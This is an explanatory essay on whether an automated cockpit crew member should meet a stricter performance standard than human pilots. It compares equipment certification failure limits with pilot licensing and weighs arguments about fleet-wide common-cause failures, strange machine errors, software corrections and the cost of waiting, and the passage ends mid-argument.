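# Should an automated crew member be held to a higher performance standard than the human crew it works with?

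## What an automated crew member is, and the two standards it falls between

An automated crew member is a system that handles tasks, cross-checks or decisions that would otherwise fall to a human member of an operating crew. A cross-check is one crew member's check of another's actions or of the instruments. The difficulty of deciding how well such a system must perform is clearest in the airline cockpit, because aviation has one set of rules for approving equipment and another for licensing pilots, and a machine that does a pilot's job fits neither well.

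### One pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that airlines fly the cruise part of a long flight with one pilot at the controls while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed this idea in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* for Europe's aviation safety regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In the version they examined, one pilot flies alone for 120 to 150 minutes. The two pilots first brief each other on the state of the aircraft, the route ahead and what to do if something breaks. Then one leaves to rest and the other stays strapped in, with the autopilot on.

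Equipment takes over part of the absent colleague's work. It monitors the remaining pilot for signs of incapacity, holds the aircraft steady if that pilot collapses, flies any collision-avoidance manoeuvre automatically, and checks the pilot's actions on tasks that are predictable enough. If something goes wrong, the pilot on duty ends the arrangement and wakes the other pilot, whose thinking may be impaired for up to 35 minutes afterwards.

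EASA also has a later concept in which one pilot flies the whole trip. The term "reduced-crew operations" covers both concepts, since in each of them one pilot does the work of two for part or all of the flight. Large passenger jets are not allowed to fly this way today. International regulations require at least two pilots, according to Harris in *Single-pilot airline operations*, and EASA's rulemaking task on the one-pilot cruise requires any change to be at least as safe as current operations.

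Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that equivalence. In one of their simulator trials, a pilot alone at the controls, dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin, made an error in choosing a diversion airport. The error stood until the resting pilot came back and the two worked through the decision together. EASA reached the same conclusion for current cockpits. It wants new equipment proven beneficial in ordinary two-pilot flights before anyone considers removing a pilot.

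The products now on show assist crew members rather than replace them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes one, FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews organise information and compare options when making a decision. Its maker insists that the pilot remains the decision-maker. EASA's first proposed rules for AI, published in November 2025, cover systems like this, which assist people or cooperate with them. In June 2026 the agency extended its concept paper to "advanced automation", where the human user may be somewhere else or not present at all.

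### What the second pilot does

On a normal airline flight, the pilot flying controls the aircraft while the pilot monitoring watches the instruments, talks to air traffic control and assists (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 report for NASA). The two swap roles, so each must be competent at both. Most of the time the monitoring pilot agrees with the pilot flying, but Alves and colleagues suggest that the occasions when he or she disagrees may be the whole reason for having two pilots.

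Airlines learned to take that second opinion seriously only after a run of accidents in the 1970s. In one, a United Airlines crew ran out of fuel. In another, an Eastern Air Lines crew became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light and flew into the ground. Both aircraft could have kept flying. These accidents led to training called crew resource management. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes it as a set of standard procedures for operating in a team with other humans. The training covers how to brief, how to share work when one person is overloaded, how a junior pilot should challenge a captain, and how the captain should respond.

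One of its habits is called "verbalize, verify, monitor". One pilot says what they intend to do, the other confirms that it fits the plan, and both then watch the result.

These habits reflect a change in what airlines expect of a pilot. Earlier generations were expected to perform their procedures almost perfectly, and they played down their mistakes because admitting one carried a penalty. Crews now learn that each of them will make errors and that the team must catch those errors before they matter. Shively and colleagues call this an innovation in aviation training. It is directly relevant to the question of standards because it means that airlines long ago stopped relying on individuals to be flawless.

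An autopilot performs a defined task and disconnects when it meets conditions beyond its certified capability, such as too many sensors disagreeing, leaving the pilots to take over. An automated crew member could not count on handing over control this way, since the one remaining pilot may already be fully occupied. Alves and colleagues therefore call for a "never give up" capability. Their example is Air France flight 447, which lost its airspeed data over the Atlantic in 2009 when ice crystals blocked its sensors. An automated crew member might have offered to hold pitch and thrust constant, the recommended procedure for human pilots, although no one could have certified in advance that this would be safe.

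The machine would also have to question a doubtful command, give its reasons and sometimes persuade a pilot who is sure they are right. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues describe this as the difference between a tool and a teammate in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*. A teammate needs more freedom to act and decide independently than any current system has.

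*Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era* (Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues, 2026) traces the reduction of flight crews from five, including a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer, to the present two. Each reduction left two pilots who could check each other. Single-pilot operation would remove that check, so developers are designing AI copilots to cross-check the flight path, monitor the automation's modes and flag mismatches between what the aircraft is doing and what the pilot intends.

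### How regulators approve equipment

Regulators set how often a piece of equipment may fail according to the harm its failure could do. They assess failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft and the people in it, whatever combination of faults produced them. The European scale for large aeroplanes, which the American one closely resembles, has four main steps.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Limit per flight hour |
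|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³), for reference only |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, smaller safety margins, perhaps injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Crew too stretched to work reliably, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

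The bottom row, the one people quote, covers catastrophic failure conditions. European guidance, as reproduced by the training firm Sassofia (2024), requires these to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. Engineers put that probability at about one in a billion.

The number comes from a division. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains it this way: the goal is that all the systems on an aircraft together cause fewer than one accident in 10 million flight hours. Assume that a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill. Share the allowance equally and each gets

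10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The figure covers one failure condition, and the allowance for the whole aircraft is a hundred times larger. A thousand airliners that each fly 60,000 hours accumulate 60 million hours. Over that time, a single catastrophic condition exactly at its limit would have roughly a 6 per cent chance of occurring once, and a hundred such conditions would produce about six accidents.

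The limit also applies to an average. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* defines this as the probability of the failure condition on each flight, averaged over all flights in the aircraft's life and divided by the average flight length. Suppose that a function fails only if two separate channels both fail, that each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, and that mechanics check both before every ten-hour flight. Each channel then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given flight. The chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million per flight, or 1 in a billion per hour, which just meets the limit. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the channels fail independently, so the result doesn't account for common-cause failures, in which one flaw or condition disables both channels.

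Some requirements apply however unlikely a failure is. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a circular from the American regulator, the FAA, tells designers to assume that any single component will fail during a flight and to make sure the aircraft can still fly on and land. A lone computer in the second seat would not meet this requirement if its failure could bring the aircraft down, however reliable it had been.

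None of these limits applies to the pilots. If every instrument works and the pilot misreads one, no failure condition has occurred. Analysts do have to describe how they expect the crew to respond to each failure and how the failure will affect the crew, according to Neogi and colleagues. The table therefore rates severity partly by how hard the crew would have to work. Other rules require equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene. Neogi and colleagues point out that all of these rules assume the aircraft is a tool and the pilots are responsible for its safe operation. That assumption doesn't hold for an automated crew member, because it is both equipment that may fail and part of the crew that has to respond to the failure.

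### How regulators license pilots

Cook, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 "Pilot" and "Flightcrew" Requirements* that aircraft approval and pilot certification are separate processes with separate requirements. To hold a full airline licence, a pilot typically has to fly 1,500 hours and pass written examinations and a flight test before an examiner. The flight test has set tolerances; in a steep turn, for instance, an American candidate must stay within 100 feet of the assigned altitude and 10 knots of the assigned speed. Regular checks then continue throughout the pilot's career, mostly in simulators, where examiners grade teamwork as well as technical skill.

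No one asks a pilot for an error rate. Holding altitude in one steep turn is almost no statistical evidence of how a candidate will fly the next ten thousand. Examiners accept the small sample because they know a good deal about people. Alves and colleagues note that pilots hold much of their skill as tacit knowledge and apply it with general intelligence. Someone who handles an engine failure well in the simulator will therefore probably cope with a somewhat different one over the sea. That inference is weaker for machines. Alves and colleagues warn that a system that learns emergency procedures from examples learns only the ones it has seen.

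Alves and colleagues nonetheless propose that a machine be "checked out" much as a pilot is, in simulated flights that include situations where the manual is no help. Assessors would grade how quickly and accurately it acted and whether the aircraft stayed within its limits. They could then compare its marks with those of human pilots in the same simulator.

A question can occasionally move from one system of rules toward the other. In September 2026, the FAA withdrew exemptions that had allowed pilots to fly some Citation business jets alone. By October, the agency was considering whether to restore the practice through a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). Permission to fly the jet alone would then depend on a certificate for the aircraft.

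### One wrong altitude, judged twice

Shively and colleagues mention a misunderstanding familiar to airline pilots, in which a controller clears the flight to descend to flight level 270, about 27,000 feet, and one pilot hears 270 while the other hears 260. If the pilot flying is the one who misheard and dials in 260, the autopilot will fly accurately to the wrong height. The ordinary altitude alert won't sound, because it compares the aircraft's height with the number on the dial, which is itself wrong. A second pilot who had heard the controller correctly would speak up. The same check might instead be done by a machine that monitors the radio, compares each clearance with the dial and warns of a mismatch.

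An equipment analyst would begin with the consequence of a missed warning. An aircraft flying a thousand feet too low could be in the path of another, though the controller and the collision-avoidance system might still prevent a collision. The uncorrected error might rank as hazardous or as catastrophic, depending on how much credit the analyst gives those safeguards. If pilots dialed in a wrong altitude once in 1,000 flight hours, an invented rate, the machine could miss no more than 1 wrong setting in 10,000 if the result is hazardous (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷), and no more than 1 in a million if it is catastrophic. The analyst would also treat a machine that has visibly switched itself off separately from one that confirms the wrong number, because only the second misleads the pilot.

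An examiner would put the same machine in a simulator, feed it perhaps thirty wrong settings across different flights, and check whether it warned in time, whether the warning was clear, and whether it persisted when the pilot dismissed it. A machine that misses 1 wrong setting in 100 has about a three in four chance of catching all thirty, and it would pass. The equipment analyst would judge the same machine a hundred times too unreliable, or ten thousand times if the outcome counts as catastrophic. A human pilot with the same lapse rate could hold a licence until retirement without anyone ever calculating that rate.

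The reverse mismatch is also possible. A simple comparator might meet a very strict limit for its one function but be useless to a pilot who wants to discuss whether the clearance made sense. Rutten and colleagues considered an aircraft that unexpectedly departs from its target altitude with one pilot on duty. They wrote that equivalent safety requires a system or procedure that helps the pilot work out and cross-check the right response, but they gave no figure for how reliable it must be.

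### What a "higher standard" can mean

People who say that a machine should meet a higher standard than a human may mean different things. They may mean that it should make fewer errors, so that if a human monitor misses 1 wrong altitude in 100, the machine should miss 1 in 1,000.

They may care more about how bad the errors are. A machine that misses wrong settings as often as a person could still be safer if most of its misses are harmless ones in empty airspace, and one that misses far fewer could be more dangerous if those misses happen when another aircraft is close by.

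Or they may want stronger proof. This demand concerns what we know about the machine, and it can leave the required performance unchanged. Someone might accept a machine that is exactly as good as a human monitor but want far better evidence than thirty simulator trials that it is. Equipment certification, unlike pilot licensing, ties these demands together, because a more severe failure condition must occur less often and requires more rigorous development and analysis. Much of the disagreement over automated crew members comes from people with one demand in mind answering someone who means another.

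Four positions compete for the empty ground between the two systems of rules:

- Under the ideal standard, the machine must make practically no serious errors, whatever humans achieve.
- Under the parity standard, it must do at least as well as a specified human doing the same task, which calls for a human baseline: the measured performance of human crews, including the errors they catch and the failures they put right.
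- A more permissive view accepts a machine that performs worse than a human would in some situations.
- Under the whole-crew standard, the crew including the machine must be at least as safe as the crew it replaces.

Official language already mixes the two standards. The European test for cruising with one pilot is a level of safety equivalent to today's two-pilot operations, which is a whole-crew standard. But Rutten and colleagues compared the device that must detect an incapacitated pilot with a person. In a 1971 simulation, crew members took an average of 90 seconds to realise that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with a range from 30 seconds to 4 minutes. Rutten and colleagues concluded that the device should perform similarly.

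## The case for demanding more of the machine than of people

Regulators already hold cockpit equipment to something close to the ideal standard, and pilots' organisations want them to treat AI the same way. ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint paper by the European and international federations of pilots' associations, calls for regulators to certify AI "to the same standard as any other system in civil aviation". Under existing rules, manufacturers seeking approval for smaller crews would have to prove that an accident caused by a disabled pilot was essentially impossible, Claims Journal reported in 2023.

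Anyone who finds the parity standard too lenient needs to explain why a machine's error is worse than the same error by a person. People commonly give four reasons: copies of a machine can fail together, some machine errors are bizarre, manufacturers can correct machines more easily than airlines can correct people, and passengers bear the risk while someone else saves money.

If a machine makes as many serious errors per flight hour as the pilot it replaces, any argument against it that still holds must be about something other than the number of errors. Requiring a lower error rate may then be the wrong remedy.

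### Copies fail together

Software shared by a thousand aircraft could make the same error on all of them at once, while two pilots on different aircraft rarely make the same mistake at the same moment. Such an error would be a common-cause failure across the fleet.

Suppose that 1,000 aircraft are in the air, each with an automated crew member that fails on average once in a million hours. The fleet would average 0.001 failures per hour. If the failures are independent, two will seldom happen in the same hour. There are 499,500 pairs of aircraft, and each pair has a 10⁻¹² chance of both failing in a given hour, so the chance across the fleet is about 5 in 10 million. But if every failure comes from one shared flaw, and whatever triggers it reaches every aircraft at once, all 1,000 will fail together.

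| | Independent failures | One shared flaw, one shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per hour | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Chance of at least one failure in an hour | About 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Chance of two or more in the same hour | About 5 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| Chance of all 1,000 in the same hour | Effectively zero | 1 in a million |
| A year of continuous flying | About nine failures, scattered | Usually none; about 1 chance in 115 of losing all 1,000 machines at once |

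A multiple failure is only twice as likely in the second fleet as in the first, but it always involves a thousand aircraft, whereas one in the first fleet almost always involves two.

A defender of the parity standard can answer that each passenger runs the same risk in both fleets. Over a long enough period the two fleets have the same number of failures, and if a death counts equally whether it happens alone or among thousands, clustering is no reason to demand fewer failures. The numerical limits in aircraft certification fit this view because they apply to an average, so a shared flaw meets them whenever an independent fault with the same average would.

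This assumes that each failure does the same harm however many others happen at the same time. Air traffic controllers can clear the sky around one aircraft in trouble and give its pilot their full attention, but they couldn't do that for a thousand aircraft, and the diversion airports would run out of room. Failures that would have ended in a delay might then end in a crash. Shared flaws are also harder to discover from experience. An airline whose machines fail independently at this rate will see about nine failures a year and can measure the problem. With the shared flaw, most operators would see no failures for decades, until all their machines failed in the same hour.

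Human crews have common-cause failures too. The Eastern Air Lines crew who flew into the ground were all preoccupied with the same landing-gear light. Airlines train pilots from the same manuals, so a bad procedure can mislead pilots across an entire airline. But it is hard to think of a condition that would make thousands of pilots fail within the same hour.

Real machines fall somewhere between the two columns. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising near Tampa when its nose pitched down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the BEA, France's air accident investigator. Twenty-two people suffered minor injuries (Daniels, 2026, *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*). Airbus came to suspect a recent version of the software in a flight-control computer,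 which left the computer vulnerable to solar radiation. About 6,000 aircraft, more than half the A320 fleet, needed a change, according to The National's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). ARY News' *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus* still described the connection with the JetBlue flight as "possible but unproven", and the American investigation remained open when Daniels wrote.

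Thousands of aircraft shared a suspected weakness, but the alert followed an upset on one of them. Radiation has to corrupt data in an individual aircraft's computer to cause such an upset. The whole fleet would fail together only if the aircraft shared a trigger as well as the flaw. A date that the software mishandles would be such a trigger, since it reaches every aircraft at once.

A regulator worried about every machine failing at once can limit the shared failures directly. Suppose each machine fails once in a million hours, and 1 in 1,000 of those failures comes from a flaw and trigger that every aircraft shares. If the rest are independent, the chance of losing all the machines in a given hour is only one in a billion. Cutting the total failure rate would lower that chance only if it reduced the shared failures.

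Diversity is another remedy. Suppose an airline gives half of the fleet a separately designed system, and each design has its own all-or-nothing flaw at the same one-in-a-million rate. A mass failure is now twice as likely, but each one affects 500 aircraft, and the chance that the whole fleet fails in the same hour drops to one in a trillion. The expected number of failures is still 0.001 per hour, so the average passenger is no safer. The calculation also assumes that the designs share no flaws, which is doubtful if two teams work from the same specification.

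Diversity within one aircraft can do more. *Aviation's Safeguard* (Freeze, 2022) describes a United Airlines Boeing 767 that lost most of its electrical power over Colombia in 2004. Mechanics later found that a single corroded bracket had knocked out both units that converted the aircraft's power, and that the backup generator had stayed off because it falsely sensed normal power. The pilots had no checklist for this. They switched off everything they could, stretched a 30-minute battery to 41 minutes and landed at Bogotá. One fault had disabled several layers of equipment, but the crew were a safeguard that didn't depend on the bracket. The same reasoning favours checking an automated crew member with a person or a differently built machine. It doesn't require the automated crew member to err less often than a pilot.

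### Errors no competent person would make

The philosophers Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, argue that we learn less from counting a machine's errors than from counting a person's. They call an error strange if it results from a change in the input that people either can't notice or would consider irrelevant, and if people who knew the truth would find the answer radically wrong.

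In the best-known example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda in ways that people could barely see, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. Other researchers have collected ordinary, unaltered photographs that cause similar errors. Rathkopf and Heinrichs also borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a man named Roger sorts pictures of cubes. He is nearly always right, but when he is wrong he may call a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks such an error should make us less confident in Roger's other answers about cubes.

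Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine an oncologist who gets 950 judgements in 1,000 right and an AI that gets 990 right. The two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. The counts alone favour the AI, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that we also need to examine the nature and size of its errors. They say we can usually ignore what kinds of mistake a doctor makes because we make similar ones ourselves and have a rough sense of them, but we have no such background knowledge of the machine.

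The trouble with this argument is that the doctor misjudges 50 of 1,000 patients and the machine only 10. If each wrong decision does equal harm, preferring the doctor means 40 more harmful decisions in exchange for errors of a familiar kind. Rathkopf and Heinrichs recognise this difficulty. They consider a rule, based on a suggestion by Humphreys, that would approve only systems whose answers are never more than a set distance from the truth, with experts judging the distance. Nobody could be certain that a system met the rule, because tests only sample its behaviour. Enforcing the rule would also almost certainly mean rejecting some accurate but strange systems in favour of less accurate, more familiar ones.

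The chemotherapy example also fits Rathkopf and Heinrichs' definition of a radical error poorly. They say that such an error needs a large space of possible answers, and they doubt that a yes-or-no judgement, which eligibility for chemotherapy is, can be radically wrong. Their other medical case, in which an AI chooses among hundreds of neurological diagnoses and mistakes a brain tumour for meningitis, fits better.

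A bizarre error can be safer than a plausible one if a person sees it before anything happens. Suppose a controller has cleared a flight to flight level 270. A tired colleague might easily accept a human monitor's mistaken confirmation of 260, but almost any pilot would notice if a machine confirmed flight level 20, which is about 2,000 feet. The strangeness of the error offers no such protection if the machine acts directly on the controls.

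Not knowing what will trigger a machine's errors is a bigger problem than the bizarre answers it may give. Pilots know that colleagues make more mistakes when they are tired or overloaded, and can watch them more closely at those times. If nobody can tell which inputs will make a machine fail, its human colleague doesn't know when to be suspicious and an assessor doesn't know what to test.

The strangeness of machine errors can justify demanding a lower error rate. In an invented example, a human copilot and a machine each make one serious error every 1,000 hours. The captain catches nine in ten of the human's errors but only half of the machine's, so one goes uncaught every 10,000 hours with the human and every 2,000 hours with the machine. To match the human, the machine would have to err only once every 5,000 hours. But if its errors were so bizarre that the captain caught 99 in 100, it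 could err once every 100 hours and still match the human. Whether strange errors call for a stricter or looser limit therefore depends on how many of them crews catch, which has to be measured.

If two errors do equal harm and are equally hard to foresee and catch, it is hard to see why a passenger would be worse off because one of them is strange. The strangeness may still affect whom we can blame, which Rathkopf and Heinrichs discuss at length, but that is a separate question from how often the machine should be allowed to fail.

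The argument better supports limits on use. The simple comparator that checks a dialled altitude against a clearance can only report a match or a mismatch, so it has little room for radical error. An AI copilot that can discuss any problem in ordinary language has much more. ECA and IFALPA warn that such systems may offer made-up solutions without making this clear to the user. They want AI to present options, show how it selected them and how confident it is in each, and leave the choice to the pilot. These limits don't change the AI's error rate, but they reduce the number of errors that become actions.

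### A correction can reach every copy

After the accidents of the 1970s, airlines had to retrain their crews to question one another. The maker of an automated crew member could write one correction and install it in every aircraft. Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December 2025, three days after its alert, fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 affected A320s still needed modification.

The easier an error is to correct, the less we should tolerate it. Imagine that 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year and that a known flaw in the automation causes one serious error per million hours. A single correction would prevent all three of the resulting errors every year. If the same three errors came from a lapse shared by 10,000 pilots, retraining one pilot would prevent only 0.0003 errors a year. A manufacturer who leaves the flaw in place is therefore harder to excuse than an airline that hasn't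 yet retrained everyone, even though both cause equal harm in the meantime.

But software updates can introduce mistakes as well as correct them. ch-aviation described the A320 software fix as essentially the reversal of a recent update, so the suspected weakness had itself arrived in an update. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the Airbus alert, which told airlines to replace software version L104 with L103+. Going back to an earlier version is relatively safe because it has already been used in service, whereas a new correction has no such history, and a manufacturer in a hurry has less time to test it.

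Manufacturers could reduce this danger by installing each correction on a few aircraft first and extending it to the rest if nothing goes wrong, but the known error would then persist longer on the rest. Some corrections are slow in any case. Older A320s needed new hardware, and the Colombian airline Avianca stopped taking bookings until 8 December while the work continued.

The argument also applies only to errors that someone knows how to remove. Rathkopf and Heinrichs wrote in 2023 that no general technical solution for strange errors had appeared. A maker can't be faulted for leaving in errors that no one knows how to remove, but it can be faulted for using the machine where such errors would be dangerous.

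Because a machine can be improved, the limit on its errors can reasonably tighten over time. A regulator might approve a machine that errs as often as a pilot, require its maker to report and correct known flaws, and lower the permitted error rate as corrections accumulate. The argument does not require the machine to outperform the pilot on its first day. If anything, a machine that starts level with a pilot and then improves has better prospects than one held to a fixed standard.

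### Who bears the risk and who saves the money

Critics of reduced-crew operations object that airlines and manufacturers would decide how many pilots to carry and would save on salaries, while passengers and people on the ground would bear any extra danger. They compare these companies to a climbing guide who saves money by giving clients an old rope. Even if the rope never breaks, that is worse than a climber choosing to climb on it.

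In its campaign page *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical*, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the world's largest pilots' union, describes supporters of single-pilot flying as "willing to gamble with safety" to cut costs. *Safety Starts With 2*, from the transport workers' federation ITF, calls smaller cockpit crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation". Money is certainly part of the motive. According to *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* in Communications of the ACM, researchers have spent two decades on automated copilots partly to improve airline economics and partly to relieve a shortage of pilots.

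However, airlines have imposed smaller crews before, cutting the cockpit from five people to two. An airline that hires cheaper, less experienced pilots also saves money at its passengers' risk. If the objection to the machine is that the airline imposes a risk for profit, it applies equally to these decisions about human crews and is no special reason to hold machines to a higher standard.

Defenders of two-pilot crews can reply that this reduction, unlike the earlier ones, might take away "the last piece of human redundancy from the flight deck", as an EASA spokesperson told Fortune (2022). In *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, the European Cockpit Association describes the airline pilot as the "safety conscience" of air transport because a pilot can make decisions independently. Pilots also share the aircraft with the passengers, which the machine's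 manufacturer does not. Reduced-crew operations would still have one pilot on board, so this safeguard would be weakened but not lost.

The most plausible claim passengers can make is that nobody should make them less safe to save money. Europe already sets this test for cruising with one pilot, and it is much less demanding than the ideal standard.

Fairness might justify asking somewhat more of the machine. If airlines keep most of the savings, passengers could reasonably insist that some of the money go into making flights safer than they are now. This is a real argument for a lower accident rate than today's crews achieve, but only by a margin that depends on how large the savings are. ALPA's statements about the savings differ. *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), an ALPA white paper, calls single-pilot operation an apparently "extremely lucrative" incentive for airlines, while the campaign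 page says that new equipment, ground-based pilots and certification would offset some, if not most, of the savings. If the campaign page is right, the public would get little in return for accepting any risk.

Imposed risk makes a stronger case for independent proof. Those who stand to profit from a smaller crew also design the machine and run many of its tests, so they have reason to read doubtful results favourably. ALPA has its own interest in preserving pilots' jobs. Whatever error rate they require, regulators therefore have good reason to want evidence from people with no stake in the outcome.

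### What the pilots' union asks for

ALPA has also argued that replacing a pilot would take artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human judgement across a broad range of tasks. Freeze, writing in the union's magazine, called AGI perhaps the biggest technological hurdle to reduced crews but conceded that it "might someday safely replicate" the redundancy a second pilot provides. Freeze cited an FAA forecast that AGI was at least two decades away. The 2024 white paper likewise called AGI "purely theoretical" and several decades away. Both forecasts predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, so they are poor evidence of how far away AGI is now.

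The claim that the job requires AGI is also debatable. Freeze reports that a 2014 NASA paper named at least two functions an AI would need if it couldn't sense, act and react like a human pilot. It would have to exchange tasks with the captain, which includes explaining its actions, confirming altitudes and recalling controllers' instructions. It would also have to monitor the captain's health and alertness. Engineers could build and test these functions separately.

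The union's best answer is that such a list covers only situations someone has foreseen. Its white paper quotes William Kaliardos of the FAA on "unknown unknowns", events we can assume will happen but can't identify in advance. The United crew over Colombia faced such an event. Kaliardos adds that automating a human task moves errors rather than eliminating them, often to places where they do more damage.

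The argument for requiring AGI concerns the range of situations a machine can handle, which is separate from how often it makes mistakes. A machine could have a pilot's range and still make mistakes as often as a pilot, and another could be almost flawless at three tasks and useless at a fourth. Requiring AGI means requiring the machine to match a pilot across the whole job, so the argument supports a demanding version of the parity standard, but not a requirement that the machine make fewer errors than pilots do.

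ALPA's recent statements go further and no longer depend on AGI. Francis (2025), in *RCO Update*, writes that the union will oppose reduced crews "in all forms, in all venues, and under whatever name they're branded". Elsewhere in the article, the opposition sounds conditional, aimed at concepts that leave gaps in safety, security, certification or accountability. The union's president, Jason Ambrosi, was categorical at an international pilots' conference in April 2026, where he said, "No business case justifies reducing the crew on the flight deck" (ALPA, *Multiplying Engagement*, 2026). ALPA's board re-elected him to a second four-year term that October (Vasile, *ALPA Elects National Leadership*, 2026). Taken at face value, his statement sets a permanent limit on use that no error rate, however low, would lift.

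The pil(union) ALPA is also asking for stronger proof about a machine that replaces nobody. Embraer's Auto Takeoff System raises the aircraft's nose and flies the first part of the climb without pilot input, with both pilots still in their seats. Brazil's regulator has certified it, and the FAA proposed conditions for approving it in October 2026. Daleo (2026) reports in *Pilot Union Opposes Embraer’s Auto Takeoff System* that ALPA questions whether anyone needs the system and wants Embraer and the FAA to prove that it won't inadvertently reduce safety. The union also complains that pilots have no clear procedure for overriding the system in an emergency such as an engine failure. Embraer could supply that procedure without reducing how often the system fails.

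## The case for judging the machine against real human performance

The argument for the parity standard is that a regulator who rejects a machine because it makes mistakes leaves the job to a person, and if that person makes more mistakes, the rejection causes harm that the machine would have prevented. Suppose the human monitors at an airline miss 100 wrong altitude settings a year and a machine would miss 80. Each year spent waiting for a near-perfect machine then results in 20 extra misses, which anyone who defends the wait has to justify.

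### What waiting costs

The best-known attempt to put a number on this cost concerns cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, modelled road deaths under two policies. One allowed self-driving cars on sale once they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver, and the other waited until they were nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out a pair of scenarios:

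| | Sell at 10 per cent safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| They cover 80 per cent of American miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| They become nearly perfect | 2035 | Before going on sale |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths than early introduction. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all of them. Kalra still didn't recommend selling self-driving cars as soon as they outperformed the average driver. She feared that a crash might provoke a backlash big enough to stop the industry, and thought the right threshold probably lay between the two policies. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse ran a company developing self-driving vehicles and stated that he had no influence on the study.

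The result depends partly on the assumption that cars improve by driving, so early sales make later cars safer. Waiting came close to matching early sales only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. That looks less implausible now, because a small fleet can evidently improve a great deal. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is less than 0.01 per cent of what Americans drive in a year, yet the company reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Delay would still lead to more deaths, though, while people went on driving themselves.

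The argument is weaker for airlines. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so cutting road deaths by 10 per cent would save about 3,700 lives a year. Airline accidents are already very rare, so a better machine would have few deaths to prevent. If a country's airlines lost ten passengers a year on average, a machine 10 per cent safer than the present crews would save one life a year. If an undiscovered flaw in the machine also caused a single crash that killed 200 people, the machine would need 200 years to save as many lives.

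Airlines can also install the machine and keep both pilots, an option the RAND scenarios leave out. If the machine catches errors that pilots miss, it can do so with both pilots aboard, and it will gain operating experience without replacing anyone. EASA wants manufacturers to take this route. The harm that parity's defenders want to avoid is therefore a reason to put the machine in the cockpit soon, but a much weaker reason to remove a pilot, except on aircraft that would have carried only one pilot anyway.

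### Which human?

The parity standard has no definite pass mark until someone specifies which human the machine must match. It could be the average of everyone who now does the job, on bad days as well as good ones, which for drivers includes people who are drunk or reading their phones. It could be a competent and careful human, who makes honest mistakes but stays sober and pays attention, or the best reasonably available human, meaning the most skilled person an operator could realistically employ. It could also be an idealised human who never gets tired or distracted but still has human eyesight and reaction times, so even this version is less demanding than the ideal standard.

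If the aim is to prevent avoidable harm, the natural comparison is with whoever would otherwise do the job, which favours using the average human as the standard. But a sober, attentive driver who switches to a car that is only as safe as the average driver becomes less safe. Airline passengers, by contrast, don't choose their pilot, so a machine that matched the average pilot would leave their expected risk unchanged. Licensing and regular checks should also make the gap between average and careful pilots much smaller than the gap between average and careful drivers.

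The baseline should still exclude some human lapses. An airline must already keep a drunk pilot on the ground, so outperforming one shouldn't qualify a machine for the crew. But the baseline should include ordinary tiredness on a legal duty schedule, because it is part of how airlines operate. A machine that doesn't tire should get credit for that.

Comparing the machine with the best available pilot can bring back the harm of waiting, even though it sounds safer. If a regulator rejects a machine that outperforms nine in ten pilots because the tenth is better, an ordinary pilot will usually fly instead, because there aren't enough exceptional ones.

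Whoever chooses the human must also decide whether to count mistakes before or after people correct them. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026), in *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, complain that developers usually compare AI with a person's first attempt. In their simplified example, a person fails at a task 5 per cent of the time and then fails to recover 5 per cent of the time, which leaves a final failure rate of

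0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent.

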